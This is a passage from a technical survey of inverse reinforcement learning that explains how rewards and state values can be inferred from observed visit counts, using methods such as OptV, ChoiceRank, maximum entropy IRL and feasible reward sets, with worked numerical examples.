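| Inverse Q-learning | 1.47 | 21 minutes |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | 11.58 | 8.1 hours |

The comparison favours the first two methods, because the simulated agent chose exactly as they assume. The speed advantage is more general, because maximum entropy methods recalculate the agent's expected visits for each candidate reward function, whereas inverse action-value iteration works directly from the observed choice probabilities.

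With less data, a maximum entropy method with a neural network did better than the count-based methods. This held for 8 to 256 recorded paths of eight steps each, and the count-based methods overtook it with more paths. At 256 paths, the observer has seen an average of two choices per cell. The count-based methods don't directly use counts from one cell to estimate choice probabilities in another, while the neural network can learn that cells near similar objects have similar rewards.

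*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trade-off for Hotz and Miller's method. In a grid of path, obstacle and goal cells, the method did poorly with few recorded trajectories, while maximum causal entropy did well. With many trajectories, the two were about equally accurate. Hotz and Miller's method was 13 to 103 times faster across the environments timed. On the largest grid, it took under two minutes, compared with three hours for maximum causal entropy.

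Neuroscientists have since used inverse action-value iteration to study animals. Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRL*, trained rats to hold a lever until they felt a vibration and then release it within 0.6 seconds. From how often each rat released the lever in each 0.2-second interval, they calculated a reward function that reproduced the timing of its releases exactly. This is a weak test, because the method can reproduce any set of nonzero choice frequencies. For a stronger test, they predicted these rewards from brain activity and used them to forecast releases in new trials. For two rats, the forecasts gave the correct interval in 36% and 44% of trials, compared with 21% and 34% for a neural network that predicted the action directly.

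Animals also change their goals, which pooled counts can hide. An agent that goes right 71% of the time may have a mild preference for R, or it may want R strongly on some occasions and L on others. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) divides the record into segments with different goals and estimates a separate reward function for each. For mice in a maze with 127 junctions and end points, this predicted behaviour better than a method in which the goals change gradually.

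## Estimating state values from counts of states alone

Calculating the log ratios above requires a record of the agent's actions. Often the observer has only the states, such as a log of an animal's positions or the number of visitors to each page of a website. To infer values from states alone, the observer also has to know the passive dynamics p(s′|s), which are the transition probabilities that would hold if the agent exerted no control. An agent that enters a state more often than expected under these dynamics is probably steering towards it.

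### An agent that pays for control

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, builds a type of MDP around this idea, the linearly solvable MDP. The agent has no list of actions. In each state s it directly chooses the probabilities u(s′|s) of the next state, and at each step it pays two costs. One is the state cost q(s), which is high in undesirable states. The other is a control cost for departing from the passive dynamics, equal to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

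KL(u‖p) = Σ u(s′|s) log [u(s′|s) / p(s′|s)], summed over next states s′

The divergence is zero if the agent leaves the passive dynamics as they are, and positive otherwise. The agent cannot give any probability to a next state that is impossible under the passive dynamics, so it can't jump straight to its goal.

Todorov illustrates the trade-off with a coin that costs the agent 1 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The coin is fair under the passive dynamics, but the agent can bias it. Leaving the coin alone has an expected cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time has a control cost of log 2 ≈ 0.69. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the agent sets the chance of heads to 27%.

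Because these are costs, low numbers are good. Let v(s) be the expected total cost from s onward if the agent behaves optimally, so that v(s) corresponds to −V(s). It satisfies

v(s) = q(s) + min { KL(u‖p) + Σ u(s′|s) v(s′) }

where the minimum is over all permitted choices of u. The two terms in the braces combine into

Σ u(s′|s) log [ u(s′|s) / ( p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)) ) ]

This would itself be a KL divergence if the terms p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)) added up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, G(s) = Σ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)), turns them into probabilities and leaves a constant, −log G(s), which the agent cannot influence. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the optimal policy is

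u*(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)) / G(s)

The agent reweights the passive dynamics by exp(−v(s′)) for each next state s′. The equation for v then reduces to v(s) = q(s) − log G(s). This equation is linear when written in terms of exp(−v), which gives the class its name. If the agent discounts future costs, γv(s′) replaces v(s′) in the policy and in G(s), and the equation is no longer linear.

The three-state example fits this form if the passive dynamics at H lead to L or R with equal probability, and the reward of 1 in R is written as a cost of −1. The difference v(L) − v(R) is 1, so the agent again goes to R with probability 0.711. The state values are 2.88 for H, 3.60 for R and 2.60 for L. They are lower than the softmax agent's values of 3.37, 4.03 and 3.03 because this agent loses 0.092 for control every time it leaves H.

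The control cost therefore affects what an estimate of v means. Todorov points out that v is lower in states from which several routes lead to the goal, since the agent can then leave more to chance. So a state can be valuable even if nothing good happens there.

The control cost also sets the scale, because it enters the total with a weight of 1. Assuming β = 1 sets the scale in the same way under softmax choice.

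### The OptV algorithm

Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, work backwards from behaviour to v. Their observer knows the passive dynamics and has a set of transitions, each consisting of a state and the next state. The formula for u* gives the probability of each transition. Multiplying these probabilities, taking the negative logarithm and dropping a term that doesn't contain v gives

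L(v) = Σ a(s′) v(s′) + Σ b(s) log Σ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′))

Here a(s′) is the number of times the agent entered s′, and b(s) is the number of times it left s. The likelihood depends on the data only through these two counts. In a single unbroken record, the number of times the agent enters a state and the number of times it leaves that state differ by at most one, so the visit counts are all the observer needs.

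OptV, as Dvijotham and Todorov call their algorithm, finds the v that minimises L(v). At the minimum,

a(s′) = Σ b(s) u*(s′|s), summed over states s

so the fitted policy predicts exactly as many arrivals in each state as the observer counted. Suppose the record of the three-state agent contains 1,000 transitions, starts and ends at H, and has 355 visits to R and 145 to L. The condition gives a discounted difference of log(355/145) = 0.90, and dividing by γ = 0.9 gives v(L) − v(R) = 1.0, as it should.

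L(v) is convex in v, so any minimum a search finds is global, and Newton's method finds it quickly. Dvijotham and Todorov also tried searching over exp(−v), but the function isn't convex in that form, and the search was slower and sometimes stopped at a poor local minimum.

OptV is fast mostly because, like Hotz and Miller's method, it never has to solve the agent's planning problem. It estimates v first and then calculates the state costs from q(s) = v(s) + log G(s). Dvijotham and Todorov's slower variant, OptQ, searches for q directly and has to solve the planning problem again at every step. They show that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of OptQ.

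Totals are enough to estimate v only if the model is right. Suppose an agent leaves hubs A and B 100 times each, and each hub leads to X or Y with equal passive probability. The agent enters X 120 times and Y 80 times. OptV infers that it goes to X 60% of the time from either hub. But the agent might have gone to X every time from A and only 20 times from B, perhaps because it remembers something that the states leave out. Both patterns give the same totals, so OptV's estimate is the same. Under the model, the full list of transitions wouldn't improve the estimate of v, but an observer could use it to see that the model doesn't fit.

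### Correcting for availability

Because OptV includes the passive dynamics, it can allow for states that are simply easier to reach. Suppose two doors at H lead to L and only one leads to R. An agent with no preference would pick a door at random and end up in L two thirds of the time. The agent that earns 1 in R now goes there with probability

(1/3) exp(0.9) / [ (1/3) exp(0.9) + 2/3 ] = 0.55

and the raw log ratio of visits to R and L falls from 0.90 to 0.21. Nothing about the agent's preferences has changed. With n(R) and n(L) for the numbers of moves from H to each side, the model predicts that on average

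log [n(R)/n(L)] = γ [v(L) − v(R)] + log [p(R|H)/p(L|H)]

The last term is log(1/2) = −0.69. Subtracting it, which means adding log 2 to the raw log ratio, restores the 0.90.

With a weaker preference, raw counts would even give the wrong order. If the reward at R were 0.5 instead of 1, the agent would go there only 44% of the time, although it would still prefer R. The corrected log ratio would be 0.45, which has the right sign and size.

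The correction depends on an accurate baseline. If the observer is wrong about the ratio of two passive probabilities by a factor of k, the estimated difference is wrong by log k, and a longer record doesn't reduce the error. In the earlier example with a second door to L, this happens if the observer assumes the agent chooses among three doors when it actually chooses between two places. Adding log 2 would then wrongly raise the estimate from 0.90 to 1.59.

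For a physical system, an observer can measure the baseline, such as how a pendulum moves under gravity and friction with its motor off. For discrete problems, Todorov usually uses a random walk over the possible next states, which is more a convention than a measurement. Dvijotham and Todorov suggest that future work could estimate the baseline, or passive dynamics, from the same data, given some regularising assumptions. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the visits from H alone are equally consistent with a strong preference for R and a baseline that favours R.

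### Tests on ordinary MDPs

Most agents choose from a list of actions and can't set transition probabilities freely. Todorov approximates the ordinary MDP such an agent faces with a linearly solvable one, choosing the state costs and passive dynamics so that each ordinary action has the same total cost in both. In a problem of when to repair a deteriorating machine, the policy from the approximation cost 0.9% more than the optimum, while a random policy cost 64% more. He had no theoretical bounds on the error.

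Dvijotham and Todorov adapt this embedding to the inverse problem, where the observer doesn't know the state costs. They must assume that any costs attached to actions are known and that the number of actions in each state equals the number of possible next states. They give no guarantee on the quality of the result either.

Their main test of the embedding is a grid world with obstacles, where each cell has its own cost. The agent can choose to move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. The move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to another neighbour at random. The discount factor is 0.5, so a cost three steps away counts for an eighth as much as an immediate one. The agent always takes the best action, and the algorithms receive its exact visit frequencies, as if they had seen an infinitely long record. For OptV, the passive dynamics are uniform over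 the possible next cells.

The policy that OptV inferred had a cost 6% higher than the optimum on the size-9 grid and 0.3% higher on the size-40 grid. Two earlier algorithms recovered the optimal policy exactly, as they are guaranteed to do when given exact frequencies, but they don't estimate values. A third estimated values, but these were quite different from the true ones. OptV was the fastest on every grid size, and about 20 times faster than OptQ, which gave the same result.

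These percentages measure the policy, which can be good even if the estimated values are inaccurate. Dvijotham and Todorov describe OptV's value function as very similar to the true one, but its scale seems unlikely to be reliable. Because the success rate is 0.9, an agent in an open cell with eight neighbours enters its preferred neighbour 63 times as often as any other. The log of this ratio, 4.1, is the same however strongly the agent prefers that neighbour, as with ε-greedy agents.

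OptV did much better than its competitors at swinging a pendulum upright, a problem that does belong to the linearly solvable class. The algorithms again received exact probabilities. OptV's policy was practically optimal, with an average cost of 13.06, while the policies from two earlier algorithms had average costs of 41.15 and 57.21.

Estimating values from finite data was harder. In another pendulum task, with 12,000 observed transitions, OptV did poorly when it estimated a separate value for every state. A version that described the whole value function with ten smooth bumps, and fitted their positions and shapes to the data, was quite accurate. As with actions that have a count of zero, the estimated v of a state goes to infinity if the agent could have entered it but never did.

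### Preferences from network traffic

Researchers who study websites use almost the same calculation to answer a different question. They know which pages link to which and how many visits each page gets, but not which links people clicked. Kumar, Tomkins and colleagues (2015), in *Inverting a Steady-State*, look for transition probabilities that would produce the observed long-run visit frequencies.

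Without further assumptions there are far too many answers. As Xie explains in a 2017 blog post, a network of n pages has up to n × n unknown transition probabilities, while the visit frequencies supply only n equations. Kumar and colleagues reduce the unknowns to n by giving each page a positive score. In the standard version of their model, a visitor on page i moves to page j with probability

λ(j) / Σ λ(k), summed over all pages k that i links to

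This is Luce's choice model, in which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Kumar and colleagues prove sufficient conditions for a solution to exist and give an iterative algorithm that finds the unique solution when one exists. In practice it converged in fewer than ten iterations, and they report that it predicted users' choices much better than competing methods on several datasets.

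Some visit frequencies can't be produced by any scores. In the three-state example, H must have a frequency of exactly 0.5, so no scores could produce 0.4. When a solution does exist, an observer who uses the Luce model is in effect choosing the least predictable behaviour that fits the counts. Bolzern, Colaneri and De Nicolao (2026) show in *Maximum entropy reconstruction of discrete-time Markov chains under partial information* that, among all transition probabilities compatible with a network and its visit frequencies, those with the highest entropy rate have Luce's form.

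Maystre and Grossglauser (2016), in *ChoiceRank*, replace the exact match with a likelihood, which also works for short records. The log-likelihood of the scores is

Σ [ a(i) log λ(i) − b(i) log Σ λ(k) ], summed over pages i

where a(i) and b(i) are the numbers of arrivals and departures and the inner sum covers the pages that i links to. With λ = exp(−v), this is OptV's likelihood with the sign reversed and uniform passive dynamics. A weighted version of the model, in which some links are more prominent than others, corresponds to passive dynamics of any shape.

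ChoiceRank starts with equal scores and repeats three steps:

1. For each page, divide its departures by the sum of the scores of the pages it links to.
2. For each page, add up these quotients over all pages that link to it. The sum measures how much exposure the page gets.
3. Set each page's new score to its arrivals divided by its exposure.

The hub with two doors to L is a small test case. Out of 500 departures from H, about 276 go to R and 224 to L. With weights of 2 for L and 1 for R and equal starting scores, the quotient for H is 500/3 = 167, so the exposure of L is 333 and that of R is 167. The new scores are 224/333 = 0.67 for L and 276/167 = 1.66 for R, and the log of their ratio is 0.90, as before. One round is enough here because L and R get all their traffic from H. In a large network, each page's exposure depends on the scores of competing pages throughout the network, so the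 steps must be repeated many times.

Qu, Galichon and colleagues (2023), in *On Sinkhorn's Algorithm and Choice Modeling*, show that fitting Luce models is equivalent to an old problem called matrix balancing. For page visits, the matrix is a table with a row for each page that visitors leave and a column for each page they enter. The observer knows the row and column totals and which cells must be empty, and fills in the rest by rescaling rows and columns in turn until all the totals are right. This procedure is called Sinkhorn's algorithm, and Qu and colleagues show that ChoiceRank is a special case or close relative of it.

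Maystre and Grossglauser tested ChoiceRank on data where the true transitions were known, but gave the algorithm only the totals for each page. The largest test used more than 1.2 billion clicks between 2.3 million English Wikipedia articles in March 2016. Another used 7 million clicks on a Hungarian news portal. As a baseline, they assumed that people click each link in proportion to the traffic of the page it leads to, which treats raw visit counts as preferences. ChoiceRank's error, measured as the KL divergence from the true click probabilities, was about a third of the baseline's on Wikipedia and half of it on the news portal.

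The improvement was smaller on 3.4 million rides in New York's bicycle-sharing system, where the algorithm had to infer where the rides from each station ended. Maystre and Grossglauser point out that a longer ride takes more effort, whereas every click takes the same effort, and that their unweighted model ignored distance.

The tests are good evidence that correcting for exposure improves on raw counts in real data, but we can't tell from them what kind of preference the scores measure. In the network model, a high score means that people tend to choose the page when they see a link to it. In a linearly solvable MDP, the same score also includes the value of everything the agent expects to reach from there. A page that people open only to get to the next one would score high under either model, so if we took the score to mean that people like the page itself, we would mistake a state value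 for a reward.

### Which states the counts can compare

The estimates in the three-state example have so far covered only L and R. For H, the likelihood contains two terms. The 500 arrivals at H contribute 500 γv(H). The 500 departures from L and R, which can lead only to H, contribute

500 log exp(−γv(H)) = −500 γv(H)

The two cancel, so v(H) can take any value without changing the likelihood. This makes sense because the agent never chooses between H and another state.

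Because v is not fully determined, the rewards aren't either. If we lower the value of H by 1 and leave those of L and R alone, the inferred reward changes from 0 to −1 in H, from 1 to 1.9 in R and from 0 to 0.9 in L. The agent behaves the same way under both sets of rewards. Dvijotham and Todorov write that in a linearly solvable MDP the policy uniquely determines the costs and values. That can be true, apart from an added constant, only if the agent's choices link all the states to one another.

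Two states are linked directly if both can follow the same state, and indirectly if a chain of direct links connects them. If the agent chooses between X and Y in one place and between Y and Z in another, the observer can also compare X with Z. Maystre and Grossglauser prove that if the states fall into groups with no links between them, multiplying all the scores in one group by the same factor never changes the likelihood. This can happen even when the agent can get from every state to every other, as in the three-state example.

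Bolzern and colleagues refute a published claim that the scores are always unique up to a common factor. In their counterexample, state 2 leads only to state 1, and no other state leads to state 1. Doubling the score of state 1 changes no transition probability, for the same reason as with H. They also prove that the scores are unique in this sense if every link can be used in both directions and the agent's possible return times to a state have no common divisor above 1. The three-state example meets the first condition but not the second, because the agent can return to H only after an even number of steps.

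If the agent could also stay at H for a step, H would compete with L and R. With passive probabilities of one third for each option, a linearly solvable agent at H would go to R 52% of the time, stay 26% of the time and go to L 21% of the time. The visit frequencies and state values would be:

| State | Visit frequency | State value | Value relative to R, from counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.576 | 2.36 | −0.76 |
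| R | 0.302 | 3.12 | 0 |
| L | 0.123 | 2.12 | −1.00 |

The agent is at H almost twice as often as at R, but the estimate correctly gives H a lower value than R. Computing the last column requires only the visit counts, the passive dynamics and the discount factor. As with action values, the counts do not determine the level of the state values.

If the agent chooses between two groups of states only in a place it rarely visits, every comparison between a state in one group and a state in the other depends on a few decisions, so it is imprecise. Qu and colleagues review results linking the accuracy of Luce scores to how well the comparisons connect the options, and prove that the same property governs how fast Sinkhorn's algorithm converges.

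Software can hide the problem by still returning a number. Maystre and Grossglauser add a prior distribution for the scores, which guarantees a single best estimate for any network and keeps the scores of unvisited pages above zero. With the prior from their experiments and the original three-state record, the estimated scores are 1.42 for R, 1.00 for H and 0.58 for L. This order happens to match that of the true state values, but the score of H is just the most likely value under the prior and would be 1.00 after any number of visits.

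## Finding rewards that reproduce the observed visit frequencies

A state's value depends on where the agent can go next, so an estimate of it can become outdated when the environment changes. Suppose someone closes the way from L back to H in the three-state example and opens a passage from L to R. The reward in L is still 0, but the value of L rises from 3.03 to 4.05 because L now leads straight to R. At H, the agent then goes right only 60% of the time. An observer who relied on the old state values would still predict 71%, but one who knew the rewards could recalculate the values and make the correct prediction.

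*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) notes that the whole field of reinforcement learning treats the reward function as the most transferable description of a task. An observer can carry rewards over to a new environment only if the observer knows the new transition probabilities and the agent still wants the same things.

### From optimal policies to feature counts

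Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a policy is optimal and look for all the rewards that would make it so. If rewards depend only on the state, every action in a state brings the same immediate reward. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the Bellman equation to show that a policy is then optimal exactly when, in each state, the expected value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other.

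For an agent that always goes right at H, this means V(R) ≥ V(L). Both states lead back to H, so the condition holds whenever the reward in R is at least as high as the reward in L, including when all rewards are 0. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the rewards that most strongly favour the observed policy over its alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives 1 in R and −1 in L. These rewards are in the right order, but their sizes come from the limits rather than the agent's behaviour.

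An agent that goes right 71% of the time doesn't fit this approach unless it is indifferent between R and L. Abbeel and Ng drop the requirement that the observed agent succeeds in behaving optimally, and they work with its visits. They describe each state s by a list of features φ(s). In their driving example, the features include the lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·φ(s), with weights that the observer doesn't know. Each policy π has feature expectations

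μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

If every state has its own feature, these are the discounted occupancies without the factor 1 − γ. For the three-state agent they are 5.26 for H, 3.37 for R and 1.37 for L.

Because the reward is linear in the features, we can take the weights out of the sum, and the agent's expected discounted reward is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. This is nearly true if the match is only approximate. With μ_E for the observed agent's feature expectations,

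|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

provided that the weight vector has a length of at most 1 and the two sets of feature expectations are at most ε apart. An observer who only wants to perform as well as the agent can match its feature counts without ever learning the true weights. If the true reward is not exactly linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest error.

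The simpler of the two algorithms in the 2004 paper finds a match as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Subtract them from the observed ones and use the differences as reward weights.
3. Find the optimal policy for these rewards.
4. Mix the new policy with the current mixture so that the result is as close as possible to the observed feature expectations. Return to step 2 until the distance is at most ε.

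In the three-state example, an observer could start with a policy that tosses a coin at H. This policy has feature expectations of 2.37 for both R and L, so the first weights are 1.0 for R, −1.0 for L and 0 for H. The optimal policy for these weights always goes right. A mixture that always goes right in 42% of episodes and tosses coins in the rest matches the observed agent exactly and earns the same 3.37. The algorithm stops there, with weights that only measure how far the coin-tossing policy's feature expectations were from the observed agent's.

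Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a driving simulator. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, and the algorithm produced a qualitatively similar style every time. Two of the demonstrations had the same measured frequency of collisions, 0.06. In one, the driver left the verge to hit cars in the right lane, while in the other, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of 0.108 for the first style and 0.009 for the second, whose largest weight, 0.81, was for the middle lane. So the fitted rewards distinguished collisions that the driver sought from collisions that were incidental. The theory doesn't ensure this, because its guarantees don't cover the weights.

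### Maximum entropy

Many policies can have the same feature counts but lead to very different predictions. After five moves to the right in a row, the mixture above would go right again with probability 0.98, because it is probably in one of its always-right episodes. The real agent's probability of going right is still 0.71.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, resolve the ambiguity by choosing, among all distributions over paths that match the observed feature counts, the one with the highest entropy. This distribution adds no preference beyond what the counts require. When moves always succeed, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The rewards that produce the match are also the ones that make the observed paths most likely, and the slope of the log-likelihood has a simple form:

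slope for a feature = observed count − count implied by the current rewards

With one feature per state, the algorithm becomes a repeated comparison of visit frequencies:

1. Guess the rewards, for example 0 everywhere.
2. Work backwards from the end of the path. The score of an action is the exponential of the current state's reward times the expected score of the next state, and the score of a state is the sum of its actions' scores. The probability of an action is its share of that sum.
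3. Work forwards from the starting state with these probabilities, and add up the expected visits to each state.
4. Change each state's reward by the observed minus the implied frequency, times a step size. Return to step 2 until the frequencies match.

For the three-state agent, we can use the maximum causal entropy version of the model from the first section, with α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. If all rewards are 0, the agent has no preference at H, and R and L each have an implied frequency of 0.25. The observed frequencies are 0.355 and 0.145. The reward in R therefore rises and the reward in L falls, both in proportion to 0.105. With a step size of 1, the search continues like this:

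| Updates made | Reward in R | Reward in L | Implied frequency of R | Observed minus implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.105 | −0.105 | 0.274 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.187 | −0.187 | 0.292 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 0.445 | −0.445 | 0.345 | 0.010 |
| Limit | 0.500 | −0.500 | 0.355 | 0 |

The reward in H stays at 0 because the observed and implied frequencies of H are both 0.5 at every step. When all rewards are zero, the implied frequencies are those of an agent that has no preference among states. Potapov and Rodionov's counting procedure lacked this baseline.

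The final difference between the rewards for R and L is 1, as it should be. As with the earlier methods, the visit counts determine only this difference, not the individual rewards. The search ends at 0.5 and −0.5 only because it started both rewards at zero and moved them by equal amounts in opposite directions.

The 2008 algorithm handles random transitions only approximately, assuming they have a limited effect on behaviour. It weights an action by the expected exponential of the total reward that follows, which favours gambles. Suppose one action gives a certain reward of 1 and another gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. The model predicts that the agent gambles 61% of the time, although the expected rewards are equal. Maximum causal entropy predicts 50%. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called the causal version the most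 popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

Path probabilities in the model of Ziebart and colleagues also differ from those of an agent that applies softmax to optimal action values. They consider three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Their model assigns a third of the trips to each route. The action-based model assigns half of the trips to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others, because the agent chooses between only two options at the first junction. If drivers used the three routes equally, an observer using the action-based model with β = 1 would infer that they value taking the shared road 0.69 more than taking the separate route, even though they have no preference.

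Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described using 22 features such as road type, speed and turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

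| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over optimal action values, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The advantage over the action-based model was statistically significant but small. The test measures only how well the learned costs predict routes in the same city, not whether they reflect what drivers care about. Researchers still use the approach. For example, *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches feature expectations to infer the rewards behind payment fraud.

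A related method fits rewards to the agent's choices in each state instead of its overall counts. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the quantity it maximises is

Σ μ_E(s) Σ π̂_E(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over states and actions

where μ_E(s) is the observed visit frequency, π̂_E the observed choice shares and π the policy that the candidate rewards imply. Here the visit frequency serves as a weight. A frequent state counts for more because the observer has seen more choices there. A consequence is that the fit can be poor in rare states without much effect on the total.

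### Matching states when the actions are hidden

If rewards depend only on states, the gradient in the maximum entropy algorithm depends only on how often states are visited, so the observer does not need a record of actions. In a large or continuous environment, however, the agent may never visit the same state twice, so the observer has to compare whole distributions of states.

*f-IRL* (2020) looks for a reward function under which a simulated agent would visit each state with nearly the same frequency as the observed agent. It measures the mismatch with an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence, and uses the simulated agent's paths to calculate the exact gradient of this mismatch with respect to the reward. For the KL divergence, the method takes the ratio of observed to simulated frequency in each state and adds up these ratios along each path. It then raises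 a state's reward if paths that visit the state more often tend to have higher totals.

When all rewards start at zero in the three-state example, the ratio is 1.42 for R, 0.58 for L and 1 for H. Paths with many visits to R have high totals, so the reward in R rises and the reward in L falls. The reward in H doesn't change, because all paths of the same length visit H the same number of times. The maximum entropy calculation moves the rewards in the same directions.

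Other methods train a classifier to distinguish the observed agent's states from the simulated agent's, and reward the simulated agent for visiting states that the classifier labels as the observed agent's. *Braxlines* (2021) describes how different choices of f-divergence lead to different methods of this type. These methods don't need an explicit density, but their rewards can be hard to interpret. For an ideal classifier, the log odds that a state came from the observed agent equal the log of the ratio of the observed agent's visit frequency to the simulated agent's. Once the two agents' frequencies match perfectly, these log odds are 0 everywhere, so an observer who used them as rewards would conclude that the observed agent has no preference among states.

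In practice, training is never perfect, and such rewards can still be useful. In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) learned rewards for transitions between states from four recorded drives of a simulated vehicle, without its steering or speed commands. All the drives began within a metre or so of the same point. The researchers then started the vehicle from positions anywhere in a 40-by-40-metre area. A planner that used the learned rewards while driving handled far more of these positions than a policy trained by a comparable method, which used its rewards only during training. This supports the case for learning rewards, although the experiment tested unfamiliar states and not new transition probabilities.

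An observer who only wants to imitate an agent does not need to estimate its rewards. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé, 2026) adjusts the settings of an image generator that removes noise from a picture step by step. The method compares the generator's pictures at several noise levels with real pictures that have had noise added, and changes the generator's policy directly to reduce the difference. On one image collection, this took up to nine times less computation than a systematic search of the settings. The real pictures provide a distribution to match, but they do not come from an agent whose preferences the researchers could recover.

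### All the rewards that fit

Each of these methods returns one reward function, which depends partly on a starting point, a penalty or some other rule for choosing. An alternative is to describe every reward function that fits. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this set for a softmax agent as the rewards whose softmax policy equals the observed one. In the three-state example with state rewards, the set contains every reward function in which the reward in R is exactly 1 higher than in L, whatever the reward in H.

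The exact figure of 1 depends on the softmax model and on β. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the model of choice with a limit on how badly each observed agent performs. They require rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which fixes the scale. For an agent with occupancy measure d, the shortfall under reward function r is

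SubOpt(r,d) = max r·d′ − r·d

where the maximum is over all occupancy measures d′ that some policy can achieve. The observer declares a limit ε for each agent and keeps the reward functions under which every agent's shortfall is within its limit. These conditions are linear, so standard software can search the resulting set, called the feasible reward set.

The three-state agent has discounted frequencies of 0.337 for R and 0.137 for L. If R has the higher reward, the agent's shortfall is 0.137 times the difference between the two rewards, because the agent should have spent its time at R instead of L. If L has the higher reward, the shortfall is 0.337 times the difference. An observer who assumes the agent is optimal, by setting the shortfall limit ε to 0, must conclude that R and L are equally good. The shortfall under the true rewards is 0.137, so a limit of 0.1 would rule them out. A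 limit of 0.14 allows the true rewards, but also allows rewards under which L is better than R by up to 0.42.

Observing a second agent can narrow the set of possible rewards. Suppose the second agent wants the same things but has β = 2, so it goes right 86% of the time, and the observer sets that agent's limit to 0.07. Then L can be better than R by at most 0.17. Adding an agent never enlarges the set, and Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new agent spends enough time on state-action pairs that no earlier agent has visited and its declared limit is low enough.

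Two proven guarantees concern how close the set comes to the rewards under which a truly optimal agent's behavior is optimal. Both assume that the declared limits exclude none of these target rewards. The error is the optimal agent's largest shortfall under any reward function left in the set. In the example, the second agent reduces this error from 0.20 to 0.08.

The first guarantee is that this error is small if some mixture of the observed agents has a low declared limit and visits states and actions almost as often as the optimal agent does. The second requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, at least one observed agent would exceed its limit. It doesn't require any agent or mixture to be close to optimal, but the limits must be nearly exact, because a generous limit rules out few reward functions. The observer would therefore have to know how far each agent falls short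 before knowing what any of them wants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such limits may be unavailable and suggest treating them as settings to tune.

Their main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that each move an agent from one cell to another. In one version, every observed agent knows about a single portal and walks as if the others did not exist, so most of the record shows agents ignoring portals that an informed agent might use. In the other version, the first agent knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on. The table shows how far the policy that is optimal under the learned rewards falls short, averaged over 20 maps.

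| Observed agents | Method | With 1 agent | With 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows more than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to likelihood methods' tendency to give high rewards to whatever the agents do often, even when a better-informed agent would act differently. The maximum entropy method also assumed that the agents' mistakes came from softmax choice, when they came from ignorance.

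A second experiment trained a language model to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each of up to five observed agents could use only one of five calculation tools correctly. The feasible-set method ranked the correct solution above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, while maximum entropy did so 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. In both experiments, an additional rule selected the reward function from the set that gave the observed agents the greatest advantage over a poor baseline policy. An observer without such a baseline can use random behaviour.

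### Preferences from a single state

Instead of a long record of visits, the observer may get only one look at the world, after the agent has been acting in it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah and colleagues (2019) infer rewards from this single state. Their observer is a robot that arrives in a room where Alice has been living. In the version Shah and Krasheninnikov describe in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (2019), Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path would knock over a vase. Nobody has told the robot to avoid this, but the intact vase is evidence that Alice cares about it, since she would probably have broken it by now if she didn't.

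The robot does not know what Alice did, so it considers everything she could have done. For reward weights θ, the probability of the observed state s₀ is

p(s₀|θ) = Σ p(τ|θ), summed over all paths τ that end in s₀

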